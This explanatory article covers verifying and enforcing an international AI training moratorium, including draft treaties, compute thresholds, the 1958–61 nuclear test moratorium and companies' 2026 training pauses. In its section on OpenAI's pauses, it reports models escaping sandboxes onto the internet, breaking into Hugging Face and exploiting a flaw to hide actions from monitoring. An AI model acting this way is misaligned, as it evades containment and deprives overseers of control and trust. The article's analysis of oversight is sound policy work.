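# Verification and enforcement readiness as a condition for ending an AI training moratorium

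## What an AI training moratorium is and what verifying one involves

An AI training moratorium is an agreement among states to stop training AI models above a stated size. Smaller training runs and the use of existing models may continue. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no state had joined one by early December 2026, as far as public records show. One proposal is that training should resume only once the parties can detect a significant violation and stop it before the violator benefits. This condition requires both verification and enforcement. Verification means judging whether a party complies, based on monitoring data, inspections and intelligence. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do once they find that a party is not complying.

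Nobody has operated such a regime for AI, so arguments about it rely on indirect evidence from draft agreements, prototype devices, export controls on chips, and the history of arms control. These sources support different claims. A working prototype is evidence that a device measures what its designers claim, but not that a rival state would allow it into a data center. Nuclear inspection treaties are evidence that rivals have admitted each other's inspectors, but they provide no evidence about chips.

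### Training, inference and the size of a run

Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. Most chips that do inference can also train models, so a moratorium that allows inference leaves a lot of training-capable hardware running. An inspector who finds a hall full of busy chips cannot tell from that alone whether the operator is complying.

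Treaty drafters measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). They measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data center chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

Getting from chips to FLOP requires a speed. An H100 can in principle do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At about 40% utilization an H100 does roughly 4 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 3.5 x 10^19 a day. The time a run takes then follows by division:

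| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These are rough figures. A violator who trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, could cut the times by up to half.

### Halts, caps and slowdowns

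*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed draft of a moratorium. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to be catastrophic. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. As the table shows, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower training threshold and five years to reach the upper one. To reach the upper threshold much sooner, a violator would have to hide a much larger cluster or link many small ones. Linking 63 clusters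 of 16 chips would cut the time to about a month, if training could run across them without losing efficiency.

The 10^24 FLOP threshold is below the compute used to train models already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 x 10^24. Their draft is therefore a halt, because nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale.

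A compute cap also sets a maximum for any single run, but the parties may set it above the largest existing run, let development continue beneath it, and move it later. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would agree on computation limits with the signatory states, and the states would give those limits legal force. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, and would probably have to. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 x 10^22 in three years.

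In a slowdown, developers keep building larger models with no limit on size, but they build them later or with longer gaps between them. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it would delay pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Smaller research runs continue in the meantime, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after an internal model bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet. Neither step is a moratorium, because each company set its own terms, can change them at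 will, and does not have to prove anything to a foreign government.

### The two tasks of verification

Most proposals focus on monitoring computing power more than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains that frontier training requires computing power, and that the hardware takes up physical space and inspectors can count it. States can also withhold this hardware, since one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

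*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, divides verification into two tasks. A verifier must check that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and must also show that no undeclared uses exist. The first task involves detecting both false declarations and truthful declarations of forbidden uses. The second involves ruling out undeclared computing both in data centers the verifier knows about and in those it doesn't.

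Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100-equivalents, all running inference on an existing model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips produced the declared outputs with that model, that the agreement permits the model, and that this work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time. If 5% of the chips were training something new, those 1,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors would also need grounds for believing that the state has no second facility, because precise metering in known data centers adds little if a hidden one can go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator looks for the check least likely to catch it, so the regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part.

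Baker and colleagues designed the framework for activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, which limits its use for a strict moratorium. Two thousand H100s running for two months deliver about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A regime could therefore meet their definition of success and still miss runs that Scher and colleagues would prohibit.

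To carry out the two tasks, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- On-chip security features let the AI chips themselves keep signed records of what they compute.
- Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
- Analog sensors measure power draw, temperature and similar quantities, from which a verifier can estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared work explains it.
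- Whistleblower programs give staff a protected channel, and perhaps a reward, for reporting violations.
- Interviews of personnel may expose a violation through inconsistent answers, even when nobody intends to reveal it.
- National intelligence agencies gather evidence through human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations, without needing the suspect state's cooperation.

Baker and colleagues class on-foot searches for hidden clusters, along with satellite images, as supplements, because a state could place a data center underwater or spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier technical report on verification gives inspectors a larger role. It says they could visit data centers, count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, starting almost immediately with existing technology. The two positions are compatible because counting chips at a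 known data center is much easier than finding a hidden one.

### Four meanings of readiness

When someone claims that verification is ready, or years away, the claim may concern any of four things.

Readiness may mean having technology that works in tests, including tests by people trying hard to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced substantially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware-based verification between rival states is possible. Some experts thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible.

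Baker and colleagues think that verification with tight margins of error might require one sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data center, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices. If existing chips proved too insecure for on-chip verification, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Verification also depends on legal access. MIRI's "almost immediately" describes what inspectors could do once inside, and MIRI notes that physical access requires a tighter and more detailed agreement among the participants. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they work much better when the suspected state lets its engineers meet the verifier regularly and in person.

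Finally, the parties may or may not have agreed on how to respond to violations. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification, as in nuclear nonproliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Possible responses range from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack. Whether a response comes in time depends on breakout time, the interval between when cheating starts and when the violator has the prohibited model. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs three days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP and more than nine months for one of 10^26. If it takes a month to get from first suspicion to sanctions, that is too slow to stop the smaller run but may be fast enough to stop the larger one.

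Verification also has to be more precise once training resumes. During a halt, any large training run is a violation, so even a crude test that separates training from inference is very useful. Once some large runs are lawful, inspectors have to tell the permitted ones from the rest. Baker and colleagues consider classification by power draw and other high-level measurements too coarse for rules that forbid only particular kinds of development. Inspectors might therefore need better equipment before the moratorium can end, even if what they have was adequate during the halt.

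### The position in December 2026

No international inspectorate for AI training exists, and neither of the two governments whose participation matters most wants to slow down. On September 26, President Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China "by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). On November 19, he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

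In September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate about a slowdown as "fear-mongering" (Emily Forlini, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Fortune, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Free Press Journal). Gao is an adviser and does not speak for the government, and he left room for restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. The US and Chinese governments have announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which limits training.

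A halt has some political support, but not from the people who would decide on one. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If governments changed their minds, they would have to decide what to do first, and proposals fall into four groups. Some would halt training first and build verification during the halt. Others would build and test the verification system before asking any state to stop. A third group would allow training up to whatever size monitors can police, and raise the limit as monitoring improves. The fourth group rejects verification as the test for resuming training in favor of another, such as evidence that developers can make the models themselves safe.

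## The case for halting first and resuming only when violations can be detected

Advocates of halting first argue that if large training runs resume while nobody can check them, each state will suspect its rivals of exceeding the limit and will exceed it too. In their view, a complete stop is easier to check than a rule that allows some large runs. They expect that delaying the halt until verification improves would make violations harder to detect, because chips would spread and governments would have time to build secret data centers. They conclude that states should stop now and resume once they can catch a violation in time to stop it.

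Few people, if any, seem to argue that detection and enforcement alone should be enough to end a halt. Scher and colleagues make most of the case for waiting until violations can be detected, and their draft agreement for MIRI is the fullest plan based on it. But they would keep the halt in place even after verification worked, until researchers had also learned to make very capable models safe. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, as Scher and colleagues quote them, are broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and do not include verification.

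### Resuming without verification

If training resumed without verification, how soon a race began would depend on what each state expected to lose by holding back alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government with a six-month lead could not wait long for proof if it suspected its rival of cheating.

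Companies already behave somewhat like this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. This is a news outlet's interpretation, and companies differ from states, but it fits the prediction.

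A halt would need little verification if governments believed they could not benefit from cheating. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its makers, so building one gives no advantage of the kind a nuclear arsenal gives. The American and Chinese governments do not appear to believe this, and the draft includes penalties for states that wrongly expect to benefit.

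A harder objection is that if states cannot trust each other to resume within limits, they have no obvious reason to trust each other to stop. Supporters of halting first can reply that cheating is easier once some large runs are lawful, because a violator can pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. This reply works only if a halt is easier to check than a limit on training.

### Checking a halt and checking a limit

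In a typical large training run, operators divide the chips into groups that process different data and exchange updates to the model's weights at every step. Groups that only answer users' questions have little to exchange. Scher suggests that inspectors could restrict the connections between groups, which would leave inference running but make large training runs very inefficient. Inspectors could not use this restriction on a data center permitted to do a large run, because that run needs the fast connections too. Scher cautions that the right limits are still a research question, and that better methods of training across distant clusters might defeat them.

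MIRI's draft is not a complete halt, however. Along with its limits on new training and on clusters, it sets a lower ceiling for existing models:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but within those ceilings | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
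| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Existing models have a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so the parties could not stop people from using them but could try to limit how much people improve them.

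For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to give the agreement's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

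The halt would still permit some limited training. Inspectors would have to make sure that a declared run of 9 x 10^23 FLOP did not continue past the ceiling, which is the same kind of problem they would face under a higher cap. Scher and colleagues therefore evidently think inspectors can police a limit if the runs are small and the inspection is heavy. A halt's advantage over a higher cap is a matter of degree, and each exemption reduces it.

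A halt is also harder to check in one respect, because if its purpose is to stop models from becoming more capable, it must stop research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, two years into the halt the same result would need about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP, and the 16 chips could finish in under three months. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

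To verify the research ban, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But a few people could work on a new method using ordinary computers, with no data center for inspectors to find, and Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A long halt makes chips easier to police than a rising cap does, but it also requires policing research.

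The thresholds are rough judgments. In an August 2025 talk, Scher put the limit on unmonitored clusters at about 8 H100-equivalents, and the November draft raised it to 16. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, but they acknowledge that the parties might have to go back to 8.

### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues think that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes. Scher adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year might set up a hidden data center before they arrived.

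But an agreed halt would also give governments warning. Under the draft, states would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their clusters and bring them into declared facilities, in addition to the time spent negotiating. Scher accepts that the United States and China might each divert some chips during that time. Scher and colleagues consider a faster timetable for the biggest sites, with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, but they worry that staged declarations would give states more chances to hide smaller clusters.

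The spread of chips is a strong reason to start counting them soon. It is a weaker reason to stop training at the same time, because a state could register its chips while its companies kept training on them. The case for stopping therefore has to rest on the danger of the models.

Nobody can reliably predict how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue that states should stop well short of that point, because a ban on training would not be enough once a model could cause catastrophic harm or largely automate AI research just by running. Inspectors would then have to control inference too. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting new training, and perhaps impossible.

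When they wrote, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference, but newer evidence weakens that judgment. UNN reports that a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Amodei says current models still cannot create their successors without people. Even so, if running today's models speeds up research that much, a ban on large training runs would leave an important source of progress in place. The finding makes stopping early look more urgent and a halt that covers only training look less adequate.

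Amodei rejects the conclusion. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). His first reason is strongest against a halt by one side, which Scher and colleagues also think would achieve little. Against a joint halt, it depends on whether China could cheat unnoticed. Yet the United States would lose its lead even under a perfectly verified halt, as Scher and colleagues admit, and a president who valued that lead above all else would have no reason to sign.

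### How the halt would end under MIRI's draft

Under the draft, states would halt with crude verification in place and improve it during the halt. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared clusters from the start. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared work, and operators would have to switch off any chips that these methods could not cover. An appendix also sketches a gradual route in which the United States and China test verification before the halt begins.

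The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies in the cases where trust was lowest.

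Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate, but they suggest several:

- a strong field of alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a single AI development project under global monitoring

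Governments might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power and other effects.

Verification is needed mainly for the last item on this list. Somebody has to monitor the global project, and the parties need confidence that nobody is running a secret rival. Verification is therefore necessary for ending MIRI's halt but far from sufficient, because the halt would stay in force without progress on alignment, even with good monitoring. If training resumed in only one lawful project, inspectors would have to find hidden competitors, but they would not have to sort lawful from unlawful runs at dozens of companies.

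The agreement would have no end date. Changing the agreement would require consensus in the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought the conditions for ending it had been met. A state wanting to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its clusters above the 16-chip limit.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

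The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons first and worked on detection during the halt. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships could detect underground nuclear explosions down to about five kilotons. On August 22, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, and to renew the suspension each year if a working inspection system was in place and the parties were making progress on disarmament. Talks began on October 31. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, but after that none of the three countries tested for almost three years, even though they had signed no treaty.

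Research during the halt made detection look harder. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that underground tests from the previous autumn had produced weaker signals than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so more explosions could pass for earthquakes. Later that year Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a violator could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about 300 by detonating the bomb in a large underground cavity. The United States began Project Vela, a detection research program that paid for a worldwide network of seismometers, but most of the network began operating after the moratorium had collapsed. The negotiators also disagreed about on-site inspections. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted about twenty.

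The nuclear testing moratorium ended when the Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, not because anyone had caught a secret test. The Soviet Union began on September 1 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, a series that must have taken much longer to prepare. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test, and in March 1962 President Kennedy ruled out any further moratorium without inspection. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 left underground testing legal because, as Scher and colleagues note, such tests were hard to detect.

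The nuclear testing moratorium gives the halt-first view some support. Rivals stopped testing for 34 months without an agreed inspection system, and the halt gave them a reason to study detection seriously. But researchers found new ways to cheat faster than they found ways to catch cheating, and no detection system would have prevented an open decision to resume. Nuclear tests were also easier to detect in one way, since explosions in the atmosphere spread fallout that other countries could detect from abroad, while a training run emits nothing comparable.

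Eisenhower made inspection a condition for continuing to refrain from nuclear testing, so the failure of the Geneva talks pushed the parties toward testing. If AI training could resume only after verification was ready, failed talks would instead prolong the halt. Governments that wanted to train would then have a reason to help build verification, but those that wanted no training at all would have a reason to delay it. The rule would also last only as long as the major powers preferred to keep it. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing about two days after announcing that it would, and a superpower that had decided to leave an AI moratorium might give similarly little warning, even if the agreement required 12 months' notice.

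### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest thing to a conditional halt in AI so far has come from companies. OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026 and restarted it after adding safeguards.

The first case involved the use of a finished model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI cut off access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

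Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company went further in August, pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

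OpenAI resumed training on October 1, ending the 11-day September pause that followed another model's escape onto the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used.

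Attacking the controls and restarting only after fixing them is a sensible model for any readiness test, and here it found real flaws. But OpenAI alone decided when the fixes were good enough. On October 22, METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, reported flaws from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Anthropic will also decide for itself in January whether to extend its delay. Amodei has said that only law can ensure widespread compliance (UA.News).

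These pauses are weak evidence about what states would do. OpenAI knows where its own chips are and what they are running, so it never had to look for a hidden data center. It also wanted to find every weakness in how it contained its models, whereas an operator in a rival state may want to hide such weaknesses from inspectors. No competitor had agreed to stop in return, so no competitor's restraint depended on OpenAI keeping its word.

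OpenAI also disclosed the restart 22 days after it happened, on October 23. For a company acting alone, that delay did little harm. Under a moratorium, a state with 100,000 H100-equivalents that resumed training without telling anyone would pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and be about three-quarters of the way to 10^26 after 22 days.

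## The case for building verification before any halt

Some advocates of verification would build it before asking any state to stop training. They argue that governments will not stop just because a rival promises to, so a request to halt will fail until inspectors have working tools. In their view, an unverified halt also gives an advantage to whoever cheats, and a halt that collapses makes governments less willing to try again. They think states should develop and test the tools now, then decide about a halt once they know it could last.

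Anthropic made part of this argument in a June 2026 post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. They wanted AI companies to be able to confirm that foreign rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

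### Why states would not stop on trust

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares companies and countries to players in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side protects itself by continuing even though both would be better off if both stopped.

Before halting, a government would need enough confidence in its rival's compliance to justify the risk of being cheated. Suppose it gains *b* from a halt that both sides keep, compared with a continued race, and loses *s* if it stops while the rival secretly continues. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability *p*, it expects to gain from stopping when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*s*, which means *p* must exceed *s*/(*s* + *b*). If the loss from being cheated is nine times the gain from a successful halt, the government has to be more than 90% sure that the rival will comply.

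Now suppose inspectors would catch nine out of ten violations early enough to prevent the loss. The expected loss from being cheated falls to a tenth, and the government needs to be only about 47% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show how imperfect tools could make a halt acceptable to a government that would otherwise refuse it.

Advocates of halting first disagree about the size of *b*. If a continued race would probably kill everyone, as Scher believes, then *b* is enormous. Once *b* is as large as *s*, a government needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will comply, even without verification.

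Better verification tools help only if both governments want a halt they could trust. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of a two-player AI race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one version, both players prefer to pause but fear being cheated, and verification could remove that fear. In another, both prefer to race. Recent statements from Washington and Beijing suggest that the two governments are closer to the second version, so a working inspection system would not by itself persuade them to stop.

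Supporters of preparing first argue that governments could suddenly change their minds about a halt. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect an AI accident that kills many people to push President Trump into direct talks with President Xi. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris ruled out a formal treaty because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also said the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The accident is only a forecast, but leaders who wanted a halt within days would have to use whatever tools already existed.

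The claim that a failed halt discredits the next one is less well supported. The 1958–61 nuclear testing moratorium collapsed, but countries still agreed to a partial test ban two years later.

### Asking for tools without asking for a slowdown

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,376 by mid-August (Deseret News, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

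*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an open letter by frontier lab employees. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

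Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A commentary in Deseret News nevertheless summarized the request as a call to slow development until people could control the models. The difference matters because someone who opposes a halt today can still sign a request for the means to verify one.

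The signatories disagree about what to do next. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao said companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with stronger transparency rules in the United States while also working on verifiable international coordination, which might never be needed.

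The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers want this option, but weaker evidence of what the whole workforce wants. Mowshowitz quotes a count showing that about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations had signed by the first evening, ranging from nearly 10% at Anthropic to 2% at Google. The count took company sizes from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still played down the danger. He doubted that the security measures and oversight the letter mentioned could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. His objection is about what people would do with the extra time, and he could still want the verification tools.

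The case for preparation also appeals to people who doubt a slowdown would be worthwhile. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter in August with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they looked for policies that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous. They also ruled out policies that would penalize cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that a few companies could capture.

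Verification is one of the seven areas that passed. Fist and colleagues want the United States to more quickly develop technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements about AI. They also want diplomacy to keep cooperation possible, and disclosure rules that would show the government more of the automated research inside companies.

If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues propose first setting thresholds for when automated research becomes too dangerous. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. They consider this impossible without preparation, and they worry that a government with fewer options would respond to a public backlash with cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

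The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reaches a similar conclusion about regulation within one country. Its preferred system would cap the risk each company may create, as measured by outside assessors. The assessors would have to recognize when a company was using AI to automate AI research. The project expects this system to take longer to prepare than simpler limits.

### What preparation could make possible

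The technical argument for investing early comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford. They asked which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
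| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A moratorium on AI training is a kind of rule on data centers. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such rules by installing specialized hardware in data centers and building a jointly trusted facility to run checks without exposing either side's secrets. Research now would make that system less expensive and ease worries about espionage, which would give governments a wider range of possible agreements later.

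Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces would use the same technology for secret work. Because they answered "no" for today under these assumptions, their answer does not prove that a simple halt can't be verified, since enforcing one might require less precision. Their "yes" for later is an engineering judgment about a system that nobody has built.

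Supporters of building verification first cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a precedent. Late in the Cold War, new methods of verifying missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union options for arms control that they had lacked.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the report, also led MIRI's draft for halting first. People who disagree about when to stop training can therefore work on the same tools. Few people are working on them so far. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop, started by the Future of Life Institute, to plan verification for AI treaties. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the company is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips to check declared work by running it again. Amodo therefore has a commercial interest in the view that governments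 need this equipment.

### Starting inside companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
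3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary agreements between companies to go better with evaluators in place.

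Yet Amodei does not make verification a precondition for restraint. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and he calls for slower progress now. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training, so the essay is not a plan for preparing a moratorium. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but he still opposed a pause.

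Embedded evaluators can see a company's training process because the company invites them in. They could give American companies some confidence in one another. The third step would require much more, because embedded evaluators could not search China for an undeclared data center.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei's proposed deal includes bans on dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on AI that automates AI development, and the possibility of a joint pause. The New Indian Express describes these as four ascending levels and says Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that led to missile limits. Its commentator objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can observe a rate of self-improvement from outside. A joint pause, the top level, might be easier to verify than the speed limit, because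 inspectors would not have to measure how fast permitted research was going.

Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips while seeking a deal with it. The Institute for Law & AI sees a tension between the two policies. Fist and colleagues expect a larger American lead to strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. Both could be right, since a weaker China might have more reason to negotiate but less reason to trust American inspectors.

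### Two treaties on nuclear testing

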